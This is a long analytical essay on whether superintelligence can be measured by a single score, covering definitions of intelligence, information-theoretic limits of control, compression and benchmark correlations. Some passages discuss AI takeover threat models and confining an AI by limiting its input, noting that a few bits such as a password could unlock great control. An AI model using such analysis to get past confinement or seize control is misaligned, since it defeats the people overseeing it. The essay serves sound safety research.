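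Without a scale, the claim that intelligence will grow exponentially makes no sense, because a graph of that growth needs a vertical axis. A single test also becomes less informative. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle looks stupid, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people lack general intelligence. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and co-authors (2019) in which classifiers mislabelled images that researchers had altered in ways people can't see. The classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the data. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also agree with Bostrom that we can infer little about a machine's other abilities from a high IQ score. One number would be more useful if AI abilities tended to rise and fall together, which is a statistical question.

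A machine could still be better than people at everything they care about. If the AI in the example raised its score for manual work from 20 to 61, it would beat the person under any set of weights. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can be ahead in this way across all computable environments, but a list of tasks that matter to people is far shorter. Bostrom's definition requires leads on such a list, and those leads can differ greatly in size.

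Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this will happen. They think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as human minds and AI have different architectures. That difference is a good reason to expect different patterns of strengths, but it doesn't guarantee that people will keep any advantage. For example, a pocket calculator works very differently from a brain, yet people have no advantage over it in long division.

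In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree with critics that it isn't, and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. They reply that animal intelligence isn't a simple scalar quantity either, yet humans are plainly far ahead of chimpanzees. By their count, humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. A gap that large is noticeable without a scale, but something like a scale would be needed to say how far ahead of people machines must be to do what people can't.

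Unevenness can also decide a contest, because an opponent can look for the weak spot. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally beats the best professionals. He used a tactic that researchers had found with another program, slowly surrounding groups of KataGo's stones, and KataGo failed to recognize the threat. Nobody could have predicted this from KataGo's rating. A superintelligence with a similar blind spot might lose to people who found it in time.

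### Speed of learning instead of breadth

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to the word "general". The group, which includes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that people only seem general because they rarely notice the tasks they can't do. They say that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, is bad at chess, because an ordinary computer can run a program that plays far better. The example also shows a weakness in using people as the standard. "Better than the best human" may be a low standard in chess and a high one in recognizing faces, because evolution prepared people to recognize faces but not to play chess.

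They ask that a definition be achievable, consistent and measurable, and they reject seven existing definitions on these grounds. They consider Legg and Hutter's unachievable because no system with finite resources could perform well across all computable environments. They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. For example, if a program has to guess the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, and every string is equally likely, each guess is right half the time whatever the method. A program that spots patterns therefore does no better than one that guesses at random.

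The theorem doesn't apply to the Legg-Hutter score, which gives simple environments more weight. Under that weighting, regular strings are more likely than they would be if all strings were equally likely, so a program that spots patterns does better than random guessing. Legg and Hutter also never set a passing score, and a measure can be useful even if no system reaches the top of its scale.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a better goal for the field. A system has this ability if it can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. The measure is how quickly the system learns new skills. This has an advantage over a list of tasks that people have completed, because such a list can't include curing ageing. If a system had learned many unfamiliar skills quickly, that would be some reason to expect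 it to learn the next one quickly too.

Learning speed is harder to reduce to one number than the proposal suggests. Suppose one system reads X-rays with 80% accuracy after a hundred examples and then stops improving, while another needs ten thousand examples to reach 80% but goes on to 95%. The first learns faster if the target is 80%, but it never reaches 90%. The result also depends on whether we count examples, hours or electricity, and on how we treat prior knowledge of X-rays. Learning speed is also a poor guide to performance on tasks that allow no practice, such as overthrowing a government, which a system might get only one chance to attempt.

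The choice of tasks is again a problem. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined "utility" or said how to decide which tasks are important, and they regard the choice as largely separate from their argument. But it can't be separated from the measurement, because if one system learns languages faster and another learns laboratory techniques faster, their ranking depends on how much each skill counts.

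Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that human brains are general, because with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For forecasting, these limits matter more than what a brain could learn without them. A person with a pencil could in principle carry out every step of Stockfish's calculations, but in a timed game would run out of time before making the first move.

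Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialized systems will outperform general ones, so the same AI should not be used for both protein folding and laundry. Yet they allow that a broad system might match the specialists if it sent each task to a specialized part of itself. If so, a collection of specialists under common direction could do everything that people fear or hope a superintelligence will do. Genewein and colleagues count millions of cooperating copies as one system. A machine that fully met Goldfeder's definition would, after some time learning, nearly meet Bostrom's. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the word "general" and the usual scale, but their proposed goal is at least as ambitious.

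### Whether "intelligence" explains an advantage

The LessWrong member XiXiDu argues in *The Futility of Intelligence* that saying an AI would win because of its intelligence explains nothing. The essay closely imitates one in which Yudkowsky made the same complaint about calling something "emergent". XiXiDu's example is the claim that an AI will use superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and so take over the world. XiXiDu argues that deleting the words "superhuman intelligence", or replacing them with "magic", would not change what events we expect.

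A commenter replied that a cheetah wins a race because it is fast. This explanation is informative because the cheetah might have won through a head start instead. Similarly, saying that General Lee won battles through intelligence rules out luck, a larger army and better weapons.

Another commenter wondered how anyone would tell a brilliant general from a lucky one. One general in sixteen will win four even battles in a row by chance. If a genius always wins and half of all generals are geniuses, a general with four straight wins is about 94% likely to be one. If only one general in a hundred is a genius, the figure is about 14%. The two explanations also lead to different forecasts, since a genius will win the fifth battle and a lucky general has an even chance. Calling a general intelligent therefore does explain something, if there are more battles to watch.

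XiXiDu answered that the post made a different point, which was that nobody can estimate from such a vague word how large or how probable an AI's advantage would be. This is the strongest part of the argument. A cheetah's speed in kilometres per hour lets you calculate when it will finish a race, but people who speak of an AI's "intelligence advantage" have no such figure.

The deletion test also works best on sentences that already state the AI's plan. One reader changed the example to an AI that takes over by doing something no human could foresee. An AI might do endless unforeseeable things, and very few of them would end in a takeover. Something has to pick out those few, and "intelligence" is a reasonable name for it. Another reader compared the word to "iron ore" before modern chemistry, when people could describe it only as the kind of rock that yields iron. The name didn't explain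 where the iron came from, but smelters could use it to identify which rocks to heat. However, smelters had thousands of earlier attempts to learn from, and there are none for superintelligence.

Defenders of the word also appealed to animals. One commenter argued that a dog would make a terrible general even if you read it a treatise on war, and would be just as bad at chess and politics. The commenter expected this pattern to continue above the human level. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, questions whether it must. Bostrom compares a future machine and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asks whether the right comparison might be an elephant and a mouse. He adds that the large growth in brains before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power. The dog example is good evidence that a difference in intelligence can be decisive, but it doesn't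 show how large a difference a machine would need.

### Three meanings in one argument

A different criticism is that Bostrom's 2014 book uses "intelligence" in several senses, and that the case for danger works only because the sense keeps changing. One critic of the book distinguishes three:

- Human range: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do.
- Single quantity: a measurable amount of general mental effectiveness, something like an IQ.
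- Planning skill: skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

Bostrom, like Good, expects a machine more intelligent than people to be better at designing AI, which relies on the human-range sense of intelligence. In his argument, the machine then improves itself at a rate proportional to its current intelligence, so its intelligence grows exponentially. This step requires intelligence to be a single quantity, because a varied collection of skills has no single growth rate. His claim that the machine would acquire all six "superpowers", from hacking to social manipulation, relies on the human-range sense again.

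Bostrom also defends the orthogonality thesis, on which almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Here the critic thinks he needs the narrower sense of planning skill. People's cognitive abilities include reflecting on moral questions and on their own aims, and the critic finds it very hard to believe that a machine could do this well and still care only about paperclips. The critic's verdicts, which are admittedly subjective, are as follows:

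| Claim | Human range | Single quantity | Planning skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid self-improvement | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All six superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals stay unchanged | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No single sense of "intelligence" makes every claim likely. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) makes a similar objection about two senses of the word. They argue that the expected leap to superintelligence requires "general" intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis requires only "instrumental" intelligence, so the two can't be premises of the same argument for existential risk. If both premises use the same sense, they think at least one is false. Häggström (2021) replied that the standard argument survives.

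Bostrom's wording is loose, as the critics say, but the human-range sense can support more of the argument than the table indicates. A person can write an excellent essay on why Stoics value self-control and still eat too much cake. Similarly, a machine might understand every argument against making paperclips without adopting a different goal. A better measure of intelligence wouldn't settle whether it would adopt one, because that is a question about motivation.

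Rapid self-improvement doesn't require a single quantity either. Some defenders restate the idea in terms of particular abilities that strengthen one another. Suppose programming skill grows each year by 20% of the current level of chip-design skill, and chip-design skill grows by 20% of the current level of programming skill. If both start at 1, both reach 1.2 after a year and about 6.2 after ten. Both abilities grow exponentially, and each has its own measure. If neither improves persuasion, persuasion stays at 1. An explosion in some abilities therefore doesn't guarantee all six superpowers, and somebody has to show which other abilities would also grow.

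An argument that AI is dangerous may not need all of them. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't quantify challenges and environments well enough to give a formal definition. They ask instead what would happen if machines became superhuman at scientific discovery, technological development, social manipulation or strategic planning. Bostrom likewise thought his patient agent with no opponents could succeed with a few narrow strengths. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

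Naming the abilities makes them easier to test, but most of the names are still broad. "Hacking" includes both finding a flaw in a program and tricking an employee into giving up a password, and "technology research" includes nearly all of engineering. Each would need its own tests, and evidence that doing well on them predicts success outside the laboratory. A system that broke into 95 of 100 test networks would be dangerous even if it couldn't write poetry, but we couldn't tell from that score whether it could persuade a guard to unlock a door.

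## How much control a bit of information buys

If knowledge converted into control at a fixed rate, we could forecast a system's abilities without testing each one. For example, if each bit a system learned about the world let it exert at most one extra bit of control, we could count the bits that reached an AI through its cameras and network connections and use the total to set an upper limit on what it could do, whatever its design. A theorem from control engineering seems to give such a rate, but a simple example with a password seems to show that none exists.

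### A limit on removing uncertainty

In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, studied devices that steer a system from many possible starting states into a few. They measured success by how much the device reduces the system's entropy. A blind controller acts without looking, like a timer that turns on the heating at six whatever the temperature. A sighted controller, such as a thermostat, observes first. The theorem is

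entropy reduction ≤ best blind reduction + I(*X*; *A*),

where *X* is the starting state, *A* is the action, and I(*X*; *A*) is the mutual information between them.

Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and you can press a button that toggles it. If you don't look first, the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off, whatever you do. If you look, you can always leave it off, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy. A report of the lamp's state that is right three times in four carries 0.19 bits, so using it removes only that much entropy.

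The limit holds because a sighted controller that has made its observation is in the same position as a blind controller facing a narrower range of starting states. Its action can't remove more entropy from that range than the best blind action could. The observation itself narrowed the range by I(*X*; *A*) bits on average, and adding the two amounts gives the limit.

*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, works through a guessing game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. A blind player should always enter the same string, say 11111, so that two of the 32 strings lead to 00000. The output's entropy is then (2/32) × 4 + (30/32) × 5, or about 4.94 bits. A player who sees some of the digits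 can adapt the guess to them:

| Digits seen | Strings that lead to 00000 | Output entropy (bits) | Reduction from 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 17 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 | 5 |

Seeing the first digit removes only 0.09 bits of entropy, while seeing the fifth removes 2.83. The theorem allows this because it limits the total reduction, not what each extra bit adds. The "best blind reduction" is larger than the 0.06 bits in the table because the theorem uses the best case over all starting distributions. If the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, a blind player who entered 11111 would remove one bit. The theorem therefore allows a player who sees all five digits to remove up to 6 bits.

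This detail undermines the usual summary of the theorem, that a bit of information gives at most one bit of control. In a harsher version of the game, a wrong guess makes the computer output a random string other than 00000. Suppose the player knows that the computer has picked one of two strings, each equally likely. The best blind guess is wrong half the time and raises the entropy from 1 bit to about 3.5 bits. A player who learns which string it is can reduce the entropy to zero, so one bit of information makes a difference of about 3.5 bits. The theorem still holds because its blind player may start from a known string, where the entropy is already zero and a correct guess keeps it there.

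For some tasks, the theorem does let us predict a controller's limits from the information it takes in. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, applied it to the logistic map, a simple formula whose values can vary chaotically. At one of the settings they studied, small errors grow by about 50% at every step, adding 0.59 bits of uncertainty each time. A controller that takes in less information than that per step can't hold the value in place. In simulations with about 10,000 trajectories, the controllers stayed within the theoretical limit, and one with a simple rounding sensor came close to it. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions a similar use of information theory in biology, where the number of signalling events limits how steady a cell can keep its molecule counts.

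However, the theorem covers only a single action, and a plan to take over an industry would have many steps. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the version for several steps as very weak. It guarantees that some strategy obeys the limit, but other strategies may exceed it because the sum leaves out the information a controller retains from earlier measurements.

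### A password worth a million bits

Wentworth, whose work on utility and description length treated goals as codes, asked more generally how much control one bit of observation can add. To measure control, he imagined giving a system a randomly chosen goal, letting it act, and seeing how much an observer could learn about the goal from the outcome. If the system can reliably bring about whichever of eight outcomes we ask for, the observer learns 3 bits. Engineers measure the capacity of a communication channel in the same way, with a message in place of the goal.

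He conjectured that observing some number of bits could add at most that many bits of control. The lamp fits the conjecture. You can't make it reflect your goal at all without seeing it, but seeing it lets you turn it on or off as requested, which is one bit of control.

The conjecture is false. Suppose a random 50-bit password guards a channel that can carry a million bits. The system enters a guess and a message. If the guess is right, the message appears at the other end, and otherwise the output is zero. Without the password, the system gets its message through once in 2^50 attempts, so it has about 2^−50 × 1,000,000 bits of control, or roughly a billionth of a bit. With the password, it has a million bits, so learning 50 bits has multiplied its control by about 2^50, or 10^15.

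The weaker rule that each observed bit at most doubles a system's control also fails, because seeing the lamp raises control from zero to one bit.

In 2005, Jafar proved in *Capacity with Causal and Non-Causal Side Information* that giving the sender a single bit of information can raise a channel's capacity by any amount. Suppose a panel has about two million numbered buttons. Each morning a coin toss disables either the odd buttons or the even ones, and an observer sees which button you pressed only if it works. Each press conveys about 10.5 bits on average if you don't know which half works, and 20 if you do. Knowing that one bit therefore adds 9.5 bits per press, and the gain grows without limit as the panel gets larger.

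Jafar also proved that telling the observer one bit can add at most one bit. The observer can use it only to interpret what has already happened, while the sender can use it to choose a button that works.

Timing matters just as much. A record of which half worked on every previous morning could contain millions of bits, but it wouldn't help with today's press, because the coin tosses are independent. A bit's value can therefore be anything from zero upwards.

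Something similar can happen when two systems work together. *On the Power of Cooperation* (2014) considers two senders who share a channel that jams on most combinations of their signals. If the senders exchange information directly, they gain at most as many bits as they exchange. But a coordinator who sees both messages can send back a few bits that steer them towards a combination that works. The gain can then grow almost exponentially with the number of bits the coordinator sends. These bits are worth more because the coordinator chooses them after seeing both messages.

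### Certainty and choice

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem doesn't conflict with the password example, because they concern different kinds of control. The theorem is about entropy reduction, which is how much more certain the outcome becomes, while the example uses Wentworth's measure, which is how many different outcomes the system can choose between.

In the password channel, a blind system that enters an arbitrary guess will almost certainly get the output zero. If the output starts as a million random bits, a wrong guess clears them, reducing entropy by about a million bits. The theorem would allow a system that knew the 50-bit password to remove at most 50 more. Almost no entropy is left to remove, but that system can now replace the zeros with any message.

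A person can be certain of keeping dry by staying at home, without checking the weather, but needs the forecast to go out suitably dressed. If we count only certainty, staying at home scores as well as anything else. Touchette and Lloyd regard reducing entropy as a prerequisite for control, not the whole of it, and define controllability separately as the ability to reach any chosen final state.

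The abilities that people attribute to superintelligence mostly involve choosing which outcome happens, not just making the outcome predictable. A patient's death makes many facts about the body more predictable, but it isn't a cure. A theorem about achieving goals would therefore be more useful, and *Proof Explained* suggests looking for one that uses expected utility.

Simply replacing entropy with expected utility in the theorem doesn't work. A system's expected gain is an average over the situations it might face and the actions it might take in each, so it can't exceed the gain from the best single pairing of a situation with an action. A blind system can achieve that gain with no information if it happens to start in that situation and always takes that action. In the password example, this system always enters the same guess, and that guess happens to be right. The resulting theorem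 therefore only establishes that no system can do better than one that guesses the password by luck, and can't be used to work out the value of learning the password.

### Are there many locks in the world?

One objection to the password example is that it is artificial. A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's question pointed out that if the whole world worked like a lock, we would have magic, since a short formula or gesture could produce enormous results. They wondered whether the conjecture might hold in worlds that obey the laws of thermodynamics.

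Thermodynamics does limit how much energy each bit of information can provide when a system has only heat to work with. In Touchette and Lloyd's account, a bit of information about a gas allows a controller to extract at most *kT* ln 2 joules of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so boiling a cup of water this way would take around 3 × 10^25 bits about the positions and speeds of molecules. But if one of two switches turns on a kettle, you need only one bit to choose the right switch. This is consistent with the thermodynamic limit because a power station has supplied the energy and your bit only determines where it goes.

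People have built many such switches and locks. dr s (2023) gives bank passwords, safe combinations and the US nuclear codes as examples in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*. Another commenter mentioned language models, which need relatively little further training to become useful assistants because they already have the abilities.

Some readers replied that the credit belongs to whoever built the lock. On this view, creating a switch that controls a thousand doors takes a great deal of optimization, and pressing it adds only one bit because the person pressing it chooses between two outcomes. This is correct for a switch, but someone with the password can choose any of 2^1,000,000 messages. Who built the missiles also makes no difference to a forecast of what an AI could do with stolen launch codes.

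Facts about nature can also work like passwords. Defenders of the password example cited Maxwell's equations, which make electronics possible, and the catalyst for the Haber process, which factories use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia for fertilizer and explosives. If one substance in 4,096 works well as a catalyst, naming it takes only 12 bits, but those bits are useful in every ammonia factory for as long as people need fertilizer.

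The objector answered that these are facts about the world's laws, not its state. To run the Haber process, a factory's operators also have to know what each tank contains and how pure it is, and this information grows roughly in proportion to the output. Laws, by contrast, are regular, so a short description covers a vast number of cases. The objector added that people learned the laws from experiments, and that a full record of those experiments would take far more bits than the laws themselves.

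The distinction between laws and facts about the state of the world explains where much of the leverage comes from, but there is still no fixed amount of control per bit. A password is a fact about the state of the world, and knowing it can give as much control as knowing a law. Counting the bits in the experimental record doesn't give a fixed rate either, because someone who reads the result in a textbook can use it without repeating the experiments.

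### Counting what a system knows about the laws

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measure how much information a successful strategy gives about the laws of its world. Their world has *n* states, with *m* possible actions in each. An observer starts with no idea where the actions lead, then learns which action is best in every state. They prove that the observer gains exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the world's laws. For example, if the world is a building of 1,000 rooms with four doors each, the observer gains 2,000 bits, or two per room.

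The proof groups all possible worlds by which strategy is best in them. Each of the *m*^*n* strategies is best in an equal share of the worlds, so learning the best strategy narrows the possibilities by a factor of *m*^*n*.

The number of bits is the same for any reward, as long as some states have a higher reward than others. The best strategy reveals 2,000 bits whether the best room contains a penny more than the rest or a fortune more. So the count doesn't show how much the agent can achieve.

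The result also assumes that the observer has no reason beforehand to favour any action or to expect any pattern across the rooms. If the observer already knew that the same door was best in every room, learning which door would take only 2 bits. The real world has many such patterns, and a scientist who finds one can act well in places nobody has examined.

dr s studied the same effect in a miniature world that consists of a single tape of bits. Some bits are the system's observations, some are its actions, and some are the target that it wants to change. A fixed series of instructions then rearranges the tape. The instructions are reversible, meaning that they never destroy information, because the basic laws of physics appear to have this property too.

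In this world, a simple lock compares two bits and, if they match, swaps two others. It consists of three instructions, each containing three tape addresses. If the tape is a million bits long, each address takes 20 bits, so describing the lock takes 180. The lock also uses up two "fuel" bits, which start in a known state and end in an unknown one. Matching one bit therefore gives the system control of another, but only if the system also knows the 180 bits that describe the lock and has two fuel bits available.

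With a richer type of instruction, a lock could swap a thousand pairs of bits without any fuel. Written out in full, its rules would take 80,000 bits, far more than the thousand bits they control. But the rules follow a pattern, so a loop can express them in about 90 bits. dr s concluded that there is no limit to how much control one observed bit can give, even in a reversible world. To get that control, a system needs a suitable lock that already exists in its world, and it must know enough about the rules to use it.

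Ignorance of the rules also makes long plans fail. Suppose the system doesn't know a tenth of the instructions, and each of these changes a random bit. On the million-bit tape, it would still know about 90% of the bits it cared about after a million instructions, but only 37% after ten million. To plan ten times as far ahead with the same reliability, it would have to cut the unknown share to a hundredth. This may be the most useful part of the analysis for thinking about superintelligence, because it connects knowledge to how far ahead a system can plan, but the figures depend on the tape world's invented rules.

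### Control over a distance

Wentworth also proved that optimization cannot get stronger as its effects spread from one layer of causes to the next. He measured optimization by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is how much the probabilities with the optimizer differ from those without it.

Suppose a general sends an order, either "attack" or "retreat", through a chain of messengers, each of whom reverses it one time in ten. Without the general, the two orders would be equally likely. The general's choice exerts 1 bit of optimization on what the first messenger hears, but only 0.53 bits on what that messenger passes on, 0.32 after two messengers, and less than 0.01 after ten. No arrangement of messengers can increase the bits of optimization, provided that the general influences the outcome only through them. This is a standard result in information theory, closely related to the second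 law of thermodynamics.

According to Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem*, the only information that survives a long enough chain of steps is what each step passes on exactly. A computer file can go through thousands of machines unaltered, unlike a whispered story, which changes a little each time. To have distant effects, a system would therefore do better to rely on things like digital copies, or to stay involved and correct errors as they arise.

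The theorem gives an upper limit on optimization. One reader imagined a video game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second, or 36 million in an hour. Anything a player can reliably bring about in that hour must have a chance of at least 1 in 2^36,000,000 of happening with random inputs.

But when a player walks away from a game, no one presses keys at random. If we compare the player with an untouched keyboard, any keystroke has zero probability by default, so even one makes the divergence infinite and the limit disappears. As with Yudkowsky's measure, the result depends on the choice of reference distribution.

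Even with a fixed default, a small number of bits can have huge consequences. Another reader asked about someone who sends a few lines of code to a remote server and so starts a superintelligence that remakes the world. Two hundred characters of code contain at most 1,600 bits. Wentworth agreed that this would count as a small amount of optimization, but said the sender would need more bits to choose the superintelligence's goal. The number of bits limits how precisely the sender can select a future, but an imprecisely selected future may differ just as much from the present.

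### Reading abilities off a number of bits

Suppose a company limits a confined AI to 50 bits of new information a day. The company could use Touchette and Lloyd's theorem to show that the AI can't hold certain chaotic processes steady, but not that the AI is harmless, because the 50 bits might be a password.

To make a forecast, the company would have to find out what the AI already knows, which locks it can reach, and whether the new bits would open any of them. Most of this depends on the AI's surroundings, so the same 50 bits might leave it powerless in an empty building but make it very dangerous in a bank.

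Limiting what the AI can send out gives a firmer guarantee. If it can give only ten yes-or-no answers, there are 1,024 possible sets of answers, so in any given situation it can choose among at most 1,024 courses of events. This holds however intelligent it is and however much it knows. The company would still have to check whether any of them was catastrophic.

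## Whether one score predicts performance on untested tasks

Anyone who defines superintelligence by a single score assumes that the score predicts performance on all the tasks expected of a superintelligence, most of which no system has been tested on. A school makes the same assumption on a much smaller scale when it admits pupils by their mathematics marks and expects those marks to indicate how well they will do in history.

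### What the no-free-lunch theorems assume

The best-known theoretical reason for doubt comes from theorems that David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, some of them with William Macready. Their search theorem covers methods that search a finite set of places, each holding some value, and never look in the same place twice. Averaged over every possible way of assigning values to places, all such methods do equally well.

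The same is true of prediction. In the earlier example, every string of zeros and ones is equally likely, so no method guesses the next digit better than any other. If all methods do equally well, there is no difference in ability for a score to measure.

Now suppose the strings are four digits long and only eight of the sixteen possible strings occur, those that change digit at most once, such as 0000 and 0011. Repeating the previous digit correctly predicts the fourth digit in six of the eight strings, and switching does so in two. Repeating is also right in six of the eight for the second digit and for the third. Someone who had tested both rules only on those earlier digits could therefore have predicted that repeating would do better on the fourth.

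Mathematicians later worked out that all search methods perform equally well on average across a set of equally weighted problems exactly when rearranging any problem's values always gives another problem in the set. The eight strings don't meet this condition, since rearranging 0011 can give 0101, which changes three times and so isn't one of the eight. The tasks people care about don't meet it either. For example, shuffling the pixels of a photograph produces static, which no one needs a face recognition program to handle.

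The theorems therefore allow a score to carry over to new tasks, but they don't show that any score does. A method might exploit the regularities of chess but miss those of medicine. Genewein and colleagues note that a specialized algorithm, such as the one used to train large language models, may beat even AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is certain to do better only as the set broadens towards all computable tasks. Researchers have to study real systems to find out how well scores carry over within a smaller set.

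### Predicting text and compressing it

Compression is the most direct test of an information-theoretic measure, because anyone can count the bits a system needs to store a text, without choosing goals or rewards.

A program that predicts text well can also compress it, using a method called arithmetic coding. Suppose a language model predicts each letter of a sentence from the text before it, and gives the next three letters probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The sender divides the line from 0 to 1 among all possible next letters in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the actual letter's stretch, which is half the line. The sender then divides that stretch in the same way for the second letter, and again for the third, ending with a stretch 1/64 as long as the line. Naming a point inside it takes about 6 bits, which is 1 + 2 + 3, the sum of log₂(1/*p*) for the three letters. A receiver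 with the same model can repeat the divisions and use the point to recover the letters. Over a whole text, this method uses at most a bit or two more than the sum for all its letters.

Conversely, any compressor implies a set of predictions in which strings with shorter codes are more probable. When developers pretrain a language model, they teach it to predict a vast amount of text, which means minimizing this same number of bits. Strictly, the total also includes the size of the receiver's copy of the model, but that share is negligible if the text is long enough.

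Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether language models that compress text better are also more capable. They measured how many bits per character each of 31 public models needed to encode web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, using roughly 100 million characters of each. They chose recent text to reduce the chance that the models had already seen it. They then compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks. The overall correlation was −0.93, where −1 would mean that scores rose in a perfect straight line as bits per character fell. A straight line fitted to the results missed the models' average scores by about 3 percentage points. The models came from many organizations and differed in size and design, so this was strong evidence of a link between compression and benchmark scores.

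However, the correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the task, as when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or general knowledge scores with compression of code. Their result supports a separate score for each field better than one score for everything. To forecast a system's success at curing ageing, one would first need to know which text to use for the compression test.

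The linear relationship between compression and benchmark scores did not hold for newer coding models. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found no clear correlation when they tested these models on the same Python benchmarks. They blamed narrow tests and answers in the wrong format, so they gave every model a little extra training on format and tested it on more languages and kinds of task. They then found a correlation of −0.956 between bits and the logarithm of the benchmark score.

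Forecasts depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose one model needs 0.6 bits per character and scores 40, and another needs 0.5 bits and scores 50. A straight line forecasts a score of 70 at 0.3 bits, while a logarithmic relationship, in which every 0.1 bits saved multiplies the score by 1.25, forecasts 78. At 0.1 bits the forecasts are 90 and 122, and the second is impossible on a test marked out of 100. Both curves fit the two models exactly, so those two results can't show which curve is more accurate at lower bits per character. Xuyang and colleagues say the fit isn't yet accurate enough to calculate a model's coding ability from its compression.

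Scores can also be less reliable for comparing models of different designs. *Compression Hacking* (2025) used a measure of compression based on a model's internal representations. Its rank correlation with ability was between 0.83 and 1 within a family of similar models, but only 0.445 across families. The measure mostly tracked the models' size. A revised version reached 0.917 across families, but the researchers designed it after seeing the original fail.

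### What reinforcement learning changes

Huang and colleagues tested only models that had no training after pretraining, because later training makes a model worse at predicting arbitrary text. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that was rewarded.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tracked models through this kind of training on mathematics problems. As training went on, a model assigned less and less probability to the solutions it had written beforehand, whether right or wrong. It improved on problems it could already solve fairly often, but got worse at those it rarely solved. Anyone who judged the model by how well it compressed its old solutions would have concluded that it was getting worse at all the problems.

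The conflict isn't inevitable. *RLP* (2025) describes a method of reinforcement learning during pretraining in which the model generates "thoughts" before it predicts the next piece of text. The resulting model was better than the original at predicting both ordinary encyclopedia text and text that calls for more reasoning.

A model's pretraining score for prediction may still forecast its ability after reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, used synthetic examples to teach them to reason, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving puzzles. For a given amount of computing power spent on reinforcement learning, the pretraining score predicted final performance well. Models that had seen more games also improved faster.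 The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics.

How much a model gains from reinforcement learning also depends on what its pretraining covered. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning helped most when pretraining had included some fairly hard problems, but not many. The share of much harder problems that those models could solve at least once in 128 attempts rose by more than 22 percentage points. Models pretrained on many hard problems gained much less. A forecast based on compression must therefore also account for the training data and the amount of later training, and developers of the strongest models rarely publish either.

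### One general ability or many

The alternative to compression is to score systems on many tasks and check whether the scores correlate. Psychologists have done this with people since the early twentieth century, when Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to these correlations, not to the number of things someone can do. A machine could have thousands of skills and still lack general intelligence in this sense, if how good it was at one skill didn't help predict how good it was at the others.

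AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Some of this agreement arises because newer models are better at almost everything. Among children aged 4 to 16, taller ones know more words because they tend to be older, but height predicts very little about vocabulary within a class of ten-year-olds. Epoch AI similarly warns that benchmarks tend to correlate more strongly when they cover models from a wide range of dates. A correlation measured across models from GPT-2 to its distant successors is little help in choosing between two models released in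 the same month.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The first combination had positive weights on every benchmark and captured about half of the variation. The second was barely distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

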